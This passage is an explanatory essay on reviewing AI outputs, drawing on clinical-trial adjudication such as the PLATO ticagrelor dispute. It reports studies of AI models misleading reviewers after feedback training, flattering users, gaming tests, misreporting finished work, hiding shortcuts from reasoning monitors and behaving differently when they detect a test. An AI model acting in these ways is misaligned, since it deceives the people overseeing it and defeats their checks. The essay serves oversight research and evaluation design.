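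The trial's investigators give different totals for heart attacks. *Ticagrelor effects on myocardial infarction and the impact of event adjudication* compares all the heart attacks found by each side, including those that did not contribute to the main result:

| | Ticagrelor | Clopidogrel | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital doctors | 580 | 618 | 0.88 (0.78–1.00) |
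| Committee | 610 | 689 | 0.84 (0.75–0.95) |

*Ticagrelor effects on myocardial infarction and the impact of event adjudication* shows that the committee added heart attacks to both groups' totals, but more than twice as many to clopidogrel's. The committee also searched blood-test results for unreported heart attacks, which helps explain why it found more. The investigators emphasise that both sets of verdicts point the same way.

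They have also defended the trial more broadly. *Review of the accumulated PLATO documentation supports reliable and consistent superiority of ticagrelor over clopidogrel* (Wallentin, Becker and colleagues, 2014) responded to an earlier critique of deleted and downgraded events. The US Department of Justice investigated PLATO and closed the case in August 2014. A spokesperson later told Doshi that the allegations "lacked sufficient merit" for the government to join a lawsuit. In a response posted under The BMJ's *US lawyers investigate trial that secured license for AstraZeneca’s antiplatelet drug* (2013), the trial's leaders said the decision should remove any remaining doubts. The decision is good evidence that the government did not find a case worth pursuing, but it doesn't explain the 139–72 split.

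Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Serebruany had brought the whistleblower lawsuit, and a co-author, Thomas Marciniak, had recommended against approving ticagrelor when he was an FDA reviewer. The trial's leaders had received institutional grants from AstraZeneca, which makes the drug.

The numbers don't fit very well with the explanation that the committee was correcting random mistakes by hospital doctors. Such corrections could make a real benefit look larger, because random mistakes tend to hide differences between groups. But if the 211 changes were all events that the committee added, ticagrelor had 9% fewer of the events both sides accepted than clopidogrel did (792 against 875) and 48% fewer of the added events (72 against 139). Even if ticagrelor is especially good at preventing small heart attacks that hospitals tend to miss, that would not explain why 59 of the 82 changed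 verdicts on vascular death also favoured it.

The pattern needs an explanation, but it doesn't show that anyone knew which drug each patient received. Serebruany and colleagues concede they have no proof of unblinding. They also suggest that the committee might have received thorough files for clopidogrel patients and incomplete ones for ticagrelor patients. In that case, every adjudicator could have been blind and honest, and the fault would lie in the files, as in the example of the nurse.

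They also concede that adjudication can't explain the lower rate of death from any cause on ticagrelor (4.5%, against 5.9% on clopidogrel). Counting deaths takes no medical judgement, but it does require complete records, and Doshi found that the published total left out 45 deaths discovered after patients had withdrawn consent.

Two Swedish researchers responded to the BMJ in January 2025 with Uppsala University's *Natural experimental evidence supports the real-world effectiveness of ticagrelor* (2025). Ticagrelor could work well in ordinary practice even if PLATO's adjudication was biased, so this later evidence doesn't settle whether it was. A new committee could test the adjudication more directly by judging the disputed events again, mixed with undisputed ones, using the original hospital records stripped of clues to the treatment.

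### Hiding which model wrote an answer

Blinding in AI review means hiding which model wrote an answer, much as a clinical trial hides which treatment a patient received. Removing the model's name is easy but not enough. An answer may mention the company that made the model, and reviewers who read hundreds of answers can learn to recognise a model by how it often opens an answer or by its frequent use of a closing question. File names, timestamps and the order of the queue can also identify the model.

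A leak can also reveal the correct answer. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) studied AI agents that ask needless questions. In each episode, an agent received a list of three items and a short instruction, such as "send the draft addressed to Sam". If only one item matched the instruction, the agent should have acted without asking which one the user meant. A simple program that was given the right item determined whether a supervisor should have stepped in, and two people checked its results on 60 episodes.

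The first annotator, who was also the paper's first author, could see each episode's identification number, which ended in a code for the correct answer. This annotator reports not having noticed the code, and agreed with the program at a kappa of 0.933. The second annotator worked from files with meaningless numbers and no answer fields, and reached 0.900, a difference of about one verdict in 60 episodes.

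The leak seems to have done little harm. In a separate blind study of 60 episodes, the first author agreed with the program every time, and the task was easy enough that anyone who read the three items could usually see the answer. On a harder task, an annotator who noticed the code could have matched the program without reading the items, and the researchers might have mistaken the high kappa for real agreement.

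Zavattari and colleagues also used blinding to check whether a fix had worked. They shuffled episodes from before and after the fix and did not tell the annotators which were which. The second annotator judged that the need for intervention had fallen by 81%, close to the program's 87%. Someone who knew which episodes came from the repaired agent might have been more willing to excuse its questions.

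In that study, the second annotator had pressed the wrong key three times, and correcting the slips raised kappa from 0.791 to 0.921, which shows how sensitive these checks are. The researchers rightly report both figures. If a team looks for slips only where a person and a program disagree, every correction raises agreement, so it should also recheck some verdicts that matched.

### Order, length and style

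Some influences on a verdict can't be removed. For example, a reviewer comparing two answers has to read one of them first. Suppose two models are equally good, but reviewers choose the first answer 55% of the time. If the new model's answer always comes first, it wins 55% of comparisons and appears to be better. Putting each model first in half the comparisons brings the new model's win rate back to 50%.

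Randomizing the order of outputs removes order bias from the comparison between models, but individual labels still contain it. A developer can measure this bias by repeating some pairs in the opposite order. The annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* were consistent when pairs were repeated this way, but they were judging similarity and didn't have to pick a winner, so a developer should test preferences separately.

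Length and style are harder to deal with because they are part of the answer. A longer reply may win because it contains a useful warning, or because it looks as if more work went into it. One way to separate length from the rest is to add it to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂ + b × (L₁ − L₂)))

Here L is each answer's length in hundreds of words, and b is how much an extra hundred words helps. The developer estimates b from many comparisons in which the difference in length varies.

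Suppose a new model wins 60% of comparisons, its answers are 200 words longer than the other model's, and b is 0.1. A 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of 0.41 on the formula's scale. Length accounts for 0.20 of that lead, and the remaining 0.21 corresponds to a win rate of about 55%. The same method works for headings, bullet points or bold type.

The 55% is an estimate of how often the new model would win if both models wrote answers of equal length. Whether that is the right measure depends on why people preferred the longer answers. If the extra 200 words contained the warning about ibuprofen and warfarin, the adjustment would penalise the new model for being more helpful. It is safer to report both win rates and have an expert read a sample of the longer winning answers. The adjustment is also less dependable once a model has learned to write in whatever way wins approval, and blinding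 alone cannot solve that problem.

### Suggested labels and summaries

Developers can speed up labelling by having an AI suggest a verdict for the reviewer to confirm or change. But a reviewer who sees the suggestion first may stop examining the output once the suggestion seems reasonable.

Suppose Ana and an AI judge label 100 answers independently and disagree about 20. Ana then labels a similar batch with the judge's suggestions on screen, and adopts the judge's label in 10 of the 20 cases where she would have disagreed. Measured agreement rises from 80% to 90%. If the judge is right in five of those 10 cases and wrong in the other five, Ana's labels are no more accurate than before. The judge looks more reliable only because Ana is no longer checking it independently.

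Clinical trials have a version of this problem. In MR CLEAN, the third neurologist could see the nurse's score and both colleagues' scores before deciding, and agreed with the nurse in 45 of 75 disputes. The nurse may have been right in those cases, or the neurologist may have deferred to the nurse's score. We can't tell which, because nobody settled the same disputes without seeing the scores.

A developer can avoid this uncertainty by recording the reviewer's own verdict before revealing the suggestion, then recording any change. If that takes too long, the developer can hide the suggestion on a random tenth of cases and compare those labels with the rest. It can also plant some wrong suggestions and count how often reviewers accept them, as long as it corrects the resulting labels before using them.

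Summaries of an AI agent's work need the same care. Few people will read the full record of an agent that has worked for several hours, so reviewers may rely on an account of what it did. If the agent writes that account, it can bias the review, as the nurse who knew the treatments could. An agent that deleted a test it couldn't pass might report only that all tests passed, and even a fully blinded reviewer would approve the work.

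A separate summariser that isn't told which model it is describing would remove one source of bias, though it could still omit something important. The developer should give some reviewers the full record and others the summary of the same work. If the reviewers with the full record return more "unsafe" verdicts, the summaries are leaving out problems.

### Who should know what

For a comparison between two models, the developer could divide the information like this:

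| Person | Needs to know | Should not know |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever prepares the dossiers | The rules for what to include | Which model produced the output, or which result the developer hopes for |
| Reviewer | The question, the output and the relevant facts about the user | The model, any suggested label or other reviewers' verdicts |
| Third reviewer in a dispute | The same material as the first two | The earlier verdicts, until the third is recorded |
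| Statistician | The verdicts, with the models called A and B | Which model is A, until the analysis is fixed |
| Holder of the code | Which model is A | The verdicts, until nobody can change them |

The exception is a third reviewer who settles a disagreement and so needs to see the first two reviewers' reasons. The first two should record their own verdicts before discussing a case.

The developer can test the blinding by asking reviewers, after they have given a verdict, which model they think wrote the answer and why. If two models appear equally often, reviewers who can't tell them apart will be right 50% of the time on average, and they would get 59 or more of 100 independent guesses right in only about 4% of tests. Reviewers who can identify the model 60% of the time would reach 59 in about 62% of tests. With 200 guesses and a threshold of 113, they would reach the threshold in about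 86% of tests.

A high score at guessing which model is which doesn't always mean that something has leaked. Suppose an old model asks a needless question in half of its tasks and a new one does so in one task out of 15. A reviewer who guesses "old" after every needless question, and "new" otherwise, will be right 72% of the time just by noticing the improvement. The developer can look for leaks by hiding the answer and asking other people to guess from only the case number, the timestamp and the layout of the screen. If nothing has leaked, they should be right about half the time.

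The developer can test whether knowing which model wrote an answer changes reviewers' verdicts by showing the same answers to two randomly chosen groups, telling one group that the old model wrote them and the other that the new model did. Some reviewers will be told the wrong model, so reviewers should agree beforehand to take part in tests that may mislead them, and the developer should keep the verdicts from these tests out of the training data. If the answers pass 75% of the time under the old name and 80% under the new one, the change of name alone raised the pass rate by five percentage points.

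## Reviewing outputs that were trained to win approval

Blinding keeps a reviewer from favouring a model by name, but it can't help when earlier reviewers' verdicts have shaped the answer itself. A chatbot writes the answer that the reviewer judges, often with an explanation of why the answer is right, so most of the reviewer's evidence comes from the chatbot. Its developer has also already trained it, on thousands of verdicts, towards the kind of text that reviewers approve. Drug trials don't have this problem, because a drug doesn't write the hospital records that an adjudicator reads or change when a committee accepts one event and rejects another.

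### How approval can rise without correctness

Suppose a chatbot is asked which clause of a 40-page contract lets a tenant leave early, and it can't reliably find the clause. During training, it answers many questions like this. Sometimes it admits that it is unsure, sometimes it names the wrong clause without giving a reason, and sometimes it supports the wrong clause with a quotation that sounds right. Reviewers who have three minutes to check the contract will probably approve the wrong answers with quotations most often. The reward model learns to score such answers highly, and training makes them more common.

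Correct answers usually win approval too, so training would also favour finding the right clause if the chatbot could. When it can't, giving a more convincing explanation may be the easiest remaining way to raise its score. This can happen even if the developer doesn't want a misleading chatbot and the chatbot has no plan to mislead.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents often misreport their work without planning to deceive. The study *why do models task game* examined agents that did this, mainly DeepSeek v4 Pro. Their written reasoning often contained nothing about deceiving anyone, with typical lines like "Let me summarize what I've done." It is unclear whether such a model has an unwritten deceptive aim or just a habit of producing plausible reports. Models that cheated more on agent tasks also invented more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a software tool that doesn't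 exist. A general habit of plausible invention would explain this, but so would differences in the developers' priorities.

### An experiment with timed reviewers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training on human feedback has this effect. It compared outputs before and after training on two tasks: answering questions about long texts and writing programs.

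On the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. On the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests. The reviewers didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training, and they earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers checked the verdicts against the answers of three to five people who had read each passage without a time limit, and against about 34 tests per program.

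The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on the general preferences of visitors to the public website that later became Arena, and the other on verdicts on similar arguments by people who had no time limit. There weren't enough human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded the programming model when its programs passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the reviewers, who in a pilot had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

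| | Reading, general preferences | Reading, untimed verdicts | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Reviewers' error rate, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-positive rate, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The false-positive rates before and after training are comparable because they cover only questions that the model got wrong both times.

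One can work out roughly where the extra approval went. Each additional wrong output that reviewers approve adds one approval and one error. Each additional right output that they approve adds one approval and removes one error. If correctness didn't change at all, then:

rise in wrong outputs approved = (rise in approval + rise in error rate) / 2

For programming, this gives (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, so reviewers approved about 14 more wrong programs in every 100, which accounts for the entire rise in approval. With the reward model based on untimed verdicts, reviewers approved about 11 more wrong answers in every 100 and about 5 fewer right ones. Their final error rate was 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two options.

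The reviewers put in as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both cases, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540 before training). Depending on the task and the reward model, between 71% and 90% of reviewers made more errors after the training, so a few gullible people can't explain the result.

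The difference was in the wrong outputs. Before training, an argument might begin in favor of answer A and end in favor of answer B. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more relevant. In one case the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and the reviewer cited them as a reason to agree. Wrong programs became harder to read, so reviewers relied on testing them instead. One passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's attempt.

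Some features of the experiment made such a result more likely. An average passage would take about 15 minutes to read, so a reviewer with three minutes had to rely on the model's argument. Rewarding a model for passing two simple tests also encourages programs that pass simple tests and fail hard ones. Wen and colleagues defend this shortcut by noting that it correlated with reviewers' verdicts (0.59) almost as closely as those verdicts did with each other (0.63), and more closely than real correctness did (0.49). Both models were also small by today's standards, with 7 billion parameters, and a more capable model can more often win approval by being right.

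The most informative comparison is a further run that rewarded real correctness. Correctness rose, and the remaining wrong outputs misled reviewers far less often. Since the training method was otherwise the same, this suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

The researchers also tried to catch the misleading outputs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Such probes had been nearly perfect at spotting flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage its work. On the models trained for approval, the probe did little better than chance. A detector that works on deliberately trained deception may therefore miss errors that training has unintentionally made convincing.

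### Flattery and other later evidence

Later studies have found related effects, but they mostly don't measure reviewers' errors. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after a model was trained on feedback, evaluators gave more than 80% of its responses the top satisfaction score, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. Misleading language rose too. On political questions, weasel words increased by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. Unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements) each rose by about 4%. These figures alone don't show that the misleading language raised satisfaction, since training may have improved the responses in other ways.

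Training can also make outputs easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to write correct solutions to school maths problems that a much weaker model could verify. As training went on, people working under time limits judged its solutions more accurately. When the researchers instead rewarded wrong solutions that fooled the weaker model, people became less accurate. Training a model to convince a checker did no harm when the reward also required a correct answer, which limits the conclusions that can be drawn from the Wen experiment. However, the researchers could require correct answers only because they already knew them.

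Giving reviewers more time helps less with flattery. If a reviewer believes that antibiotics cure colds and the chatbot agrees, the reply will look correct however long they study it. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic's preference data by Sharma and colleagues. People were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and training a model to score well on such preferences sometimes made it less truthful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering.

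*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that more human feedback could make a model worse if every round rewards agreement. Oversight usually assumes that human corrections improve a model. The paper does not measure this effect, and its argument depends on who gives the feedback, because a reviewer who has the right answer would mark the flattering reply down.

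*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes conditions under which a bias in the preference data passes into the reward model and then into the finished chatbot. This suggests checking the labels before training on them. A developer could take 200 questions with known answers, have the user state a false belief in each, and count how often reviewers prefer the reply that agrees with it. If they do so in 60 cases, the reward model will be trained on many examples that favor flattery.

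The developer's usual tests may not reveal the problem afterwards. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a preregistered study of open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, concludes that standard evaluation missed the failure under study. It describes a similar finding about a much larger model, in which monitoring flagged "grader sycophancy" in the model's reasoning in 27% of episodes, but the developer's standard audit found the model about as well aligned as before that training.

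### Penalising what a grader can read

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a reviewer something to check besides the finished work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%. One agent, asked to update a set of tests, wrote in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, but it reported to the user that the tests were converted and put a tick beside them. A reviewer who read only the report would probably have approved the work.

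An AI monitor can read this reasoning too. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for cheating on coding tasks by o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model. Reading o3-mini's reasoning could be far more effective than watching only its actions.

Penalising a model in training when its reasoning mentions a shortcut can lead it to take shortcuts without mentioning them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. Over the run, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common.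 The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% is a count of words, so it doesn't mean that 61% of the shortcuts became unmentioned. The reasoning mentioned about 89 of every 100 shortcuts at the start and about 64 at the end. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, from 100 to 126, then the mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80, while the unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46. In that case, a monitor that counted mentions would have reported a modest drop in cheating when cheating had increased.

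The penalty is the more likely reason the model stopped discussing shortcuts, though they may simply have become routine. In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning from the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. Both the effect and the comparison come from very few runs.

A model's reasoning can be dishonest even when training doesn't grade it. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers added a standard penalty for straying too far from the model's original outputs. The model still learned to cheat, but its reasoning presented the work as a real attempt to solve the problem, even though nobody had penalised it for mentioning cheating.

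Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn of the same danger with automatic monitors in general, because penalising the cheating a monitor catches can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor can't catch. They instead confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they remove after training. In small models with simple monitors, this could prevent even cheating the monitors had missed, and the models still learned the task.

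A developer can keep some reviewers, and some kinds of evidence, out of training. If approval from the reviewers who supply training labels keeps rising while the separate group's ratings do not improve, the model may have learned to appeal to the first group's habits. The second group should have more time or better evidence, since a group with the same weaknesses would make the same mistakes.

### Models that recognise a test

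Even a reviewer who never makes a mistake can judge only the behaviour a system shows. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, uses "monitorability" to mean how well monitors can catch a system that misbehaves (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The research behind that publication, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than expected.

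One concern is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. It also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts, and that OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote much less reasoning after being told about a monitor.

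A model can consider that it is being tested and still behave as it would anywhere else. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, in which an AI judge linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three other recent Anthropic models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

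A small experiment suggests the change can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without an opening line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
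| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The author calls the work, which took only a couple of days, "very tentative". But if the pattern holds, someone who used only the labelled version and judged every run correctly would conclude that Fable 5.1 cheats nearly eight times as often as Fable 5.2. It cheats less than twice as often on the unlabelled version, so the first figure would be misleading, and hiring more reviewers would make it more precise without correcting it.

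Patients may also behave differently because they are in a trial, for example by taking every pill, but blinding makes that about equally likely in both groups. Two AI models may differ in how readily they detect a test, so a developer comparing them can't assume that the effect of being tested cancels out. The developer can run the same tasks with and without clues that they are tests, and have reviewers judge a sample of work from ordinary use, as Zhang did with the coding sessions.

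peralice also came close to overruling an AI grader that was right. The grader had marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, but the model's account of its work was so plausible that the grader seemed to have a bug. On closer inspection, the code used different numbers from the ones the model had described.

### Helping reviewers with critiques, debate and smaller tasks

Another AI might help a person check an answer that is too long or too convincing to check alone. It can write a critique, argue against the answer in a debate, or split the work into parts that the person can follow. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had mostly not tested these methods on the subtle, misleading errors that remain after training for approval.

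In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave people AI-written critiques of summaries. The critiques helped them find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws in summaries that humans had written to mislead.

Critiques can also raise false alarms. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained to criticise AI-written code. On naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time, and it caught more bugs than those reviewers did. But it also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a reviewer to reject good code. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer that didn't exist, so the human contribution in that set-up was mostly to throw out bad criticisms.

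The evidence on debate is mixed. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues showed people arguments for a right and a wrong answer, followed by counter-arguments. People did about as well without the arguments and counter-arguments. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two AI models argue for opposite answers about a story that the human judge couldn't read. Judges were right 88% of the time with the debate and 60% without it.

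Part of that gap exists because the judges had little information without the debate, and guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The AI debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. A check like that would have exposed the invented evidence in the Wen experiment, but it would not have caught a real sentence taken out of context.

Training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate, whereas training for approval in the Wen experiment made reviewers less accurate. This is probably because each debater faced an opponent with an incentive to expose its mistakes. Such an opponent should help most when it can point to something short that the judge can verify, and much less if both models share the same misconception or if recognizing the mistake requires training the judge lacks, such as a chemistry degree.

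Splitting work into parts can make it easier to follow. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024), another team led by Wen had an AI break programs into smaller pieces for people to understand and repair. Non-experts solved 33.3% more problems, worked 3.3 times as fast and matched experts who had no help. The risk is missing a problem that none of the parts cover, as happened with the medical checklist and the head injury, when every part passed but nobody had asked about the danger. Someone still has to check that the pieces together do what the user needed.

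### When reviewers trust the help too much

Reviewers can also rely on an AI's help instead of their own judgement. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. With correct suggestions, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. With wrong ones, the least experienced were right 20% of the time, and even the most experienced were right only 45% of the time.

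A developer therefore needs to know how reviewers do when the help is wrong, as well as how they do on average. Imagine that reviewers working alone are right 70% of the time. With an AI critic's help, they are right 92% of the time when the critic is right and 35% when it is wrong. If the critic is right on a share c of the cases:

accuracy with help = 0.92 × c + 0.35 × (1 − c)

With a critic that is right 80% of the time, the reviewers reach 81% accuracy, only one point higher than the critic alone. If the critic's accuracy falls below about 61%, the reviewers do worse with it than without it.

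If the developer rewards a model for outputs that pass the assisted review, training may lead the model to produce the errors that the critic misses. The critic's score from before training would then be a poor guide to how well it works afterwards. The developer should test the critic again on the trained model's outputs, using cases with known answers, and compare the reviewers alone, the critic alone and the two together.

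### When checking is easier than producing

Judging an answer is often easier than writing one, as training on human feedback assumes, but that depends on what the reviewer has to show. A reviewer can show that an answer is wrong by finding one clear mistake, but may have to rule out every mistake it could contain to show that it is right.

| Output | Quick check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
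| Solution to an equation | Substitute it back in | Whether it was the right equation |
| Quotation from a report | Search the report | Whether the context changes its meaning |
| Program | Run some tests | Inputs that nobody tested |
| Summary of a long report | Compare each claim with the report | Anything important that it omits |
| "This code has no security flaws" | None | Whether it is true |

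For the last two, a thorough check can take as long as doing the work. The reviewer has to read the report to know what a summary leaves out. A critic helps a great deal if it finds an omission, because the reviewer can confirm it in a minute. But if it finds nothing, the reviewer's only evidence that nothing is missing is the critic's output.

Time limits can make an easy check hard. On the reading task in the Wen experiment, reviewers did not do much better than guessing even before the model was trained for approval, because they had too little time to verify anything. The developer can make such checks easier by requiring the model to cite the exact page or line supporting each claim, and by paying reviewers for enough time to look it up.

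It also helps to let reviewers say that they couldn't verify an answer. Wen and colleagues discouraged this because they wanted definite verdicts. On the programming task, an "unsure" verdict paid $2, the same as a wrong verdict given with 75% confidence, so a reviewer in doubt lost nothing by guessing at that confidence. A developer collecting training labels should pay at least as much for an honest "can't tell" as for a lucky guess, and send the unverified answers to someone with more time.

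## Choosing how many reviewers to use, which cases they see and how to combine their verdicts

More time per case costs money, and so does a second or third reviewer. Extra reviewers are worth paying for only if they are unlikely to repeat the first one's mistakes.

Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, start with three adjudicators who each wrongly count 10% of non-events as events. The trial uses the majority verdict, so it goes wrong only when at least two of them do. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is:

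3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

So the false-positive rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. If the three reviewers always make the same mistakes, it stays at 10%, even though the trial has paid for two more reviewers.

Kahan and colleagues simulated a trial of 1,000 patients that would detect a real effect 80% of the time if every verdict were right. They gave each adjudicator an error rate of 20% on both events and non-events. Using three adjudicators instead of one raised the chance of detecting the effect from 40.1% to 55.9% when the correlation between adjudicators was 0.10, but only from 39.6% to 39.7% when it was 0.90.

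The same kind of model shows how often the majority is wrong when each reviewer is wrong 20% of the time:

| Correlation between errors | One reviewer | Three | Five | Seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 3.3% |
| 0.10 | 20% | 12.9% | 9.8% | 8.1% |
| 0.50 | 20% | 18.4% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| 0.90 | 20% | 19.9% | 19.9% | 19.9% |

Kahan and colleagues conclude that more than three adjudicators will rarely help much, because published correlations are often above 0.50. This conclusion is weakly supported, because the correlation in their simulation is between adjudicators' errors, while the published figures measure agreement, and people also agree when they are both right. Suppose half of the cases are events and two adjudicators each get 10% wrong, independently. They agree on 82% of cases and have a kappa of 0.64, although the correlation between their errors is zero. Measuring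 the correlation between errors requires cases with known answers.

When positive cases are rare, adding votes can even increase the share that reviewers miss. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students classified pictures of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of them on average, and majority votes of three, five and seven students missed more. People who seldom see a positive case all become more likely to answer "negative". When 25% of the cells were cancerous, extra votes reduced the misses.

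Combining reviewers with different strengths can help. If nobody knows whether hospital doctors or central adjudicators are more accurate, Kahan and colleagues suggest using one hospital doctor and two central adjudicators. If the doctor has a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 10%, each adjudicator has the reverse, and their errors are independent, a majority vote of the mixed panel has a false-positive rate of 4.6% and a false-negative rate of 7.2%. Three central adjudicators would have rates of 2.8% and 10.4%. But a majority vote is a poor way to use a specialist, because two laypeople reviewing a dangerous recipe with a chemist can outvote the only person who understands it.

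### Sending experts only the flagged cases

Expert time is expensive, so a developer may have a cheap filter read everything and send experts only what it flags. Drug trials often do the same, with hospital doctors in place of the filter. An output then counts as unsafe only if both stages say so. If the two stages err independently:

false-positive rate = filter's rate × experts' rate

false-negative rate = filter's rate + experts' rate − (filter's rate × experts' rate)

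False alarms become rarer because they have to get past two checks. Misses add up, because the experts can't catch an error in an output they never see. Kahan and colleagues point out that the design is inconsistent, since it treats the first reviewer as unreliable when they report an event but as reliable when they report none.

Suppose 400 of 10,000 AI outputs are unsafe. The filter misses 20% of the unsafe outputs and flags 10% of the safe ones, while the experts misjudge 5% of each. The last column shows a more cautious filter that clears only obviously safe outputs. It misses 2% of the unsafe outputs but flags 40% of the safe ones.

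| | Experts read everything | Experts read flagged outputs | Experts read all but clear negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs the experts read | 10,000 | 1,280 | 4,232 |
| Unsafe outputs missed | 20 | 96 | 28 |
| Safe outputs marked unsafe | 480 | 48 | 192 |

Sending only flagged outputs raises the miss rate from 5% to 24%, but it cuts the total number of wrong verdicts from 500 to 144 because safe outputs are much more common than unsafe ones. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would choose this design, even though it misses nearly five times as many unsafe outputs. The design would also be worse for comparing two models, because misses and false alarms shrink the measured difference in proportion to their rates, regardless of how many cases each rate is based on.

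This calculation may understate the case for the filter because it assumes that experts are equally careful whatever they are sent. Only 4% of the full stream is unsafe, compared with 25% of the flagged outputs. If experts behave like the students in the blood cell study, they may miss far more than 5% of the unsafe outputs when they read everything. If they miss more than 24%, the flagged-only design would miss fewer. Trained experts may not be as easily swayed as undergraduates, but a developer can check by slipping known unsafe outputs into both streams.

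Cases with known answers can also reduce the problem. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a medical labelling platform that mixes such cases in with unlabelled images and tells people how they did on them. Cancerous cells always made up 20% of the unlabelled images. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells in the feedback images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled images.

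Kahan and colleagues recommend the approach in the last column of the table, in which first reviewers pass on everything that could possibly be an event. This works only if they can recognise clear negatives, so the developer should also have experts read a random sample of the cleared outputs. The original filter would clear 8,720 outputs, 80 of them unsafe, and a random sample of 500 would almost certainly include at least one unsafe output. The cautious filter would clear 5,768, only 8 of them unsafe, and a sample of 500 would include no unsafe outputs about half the time. A sample with no unsafe outputs therefore doesn't prove that the filter misses nothing. The experts would also wrongly flag about 25 safe outputs in either sample, so someone else should check whatever they flag before the developer concludes that the filter missed it.

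### Separate votes or a discussion

Reviewers who discuss a case can correct each other. One may have noticed that the user takes warfarin, and the others will change their verdicts once they hear it. But discussion can also spread one confident person's mistake to the whole group.

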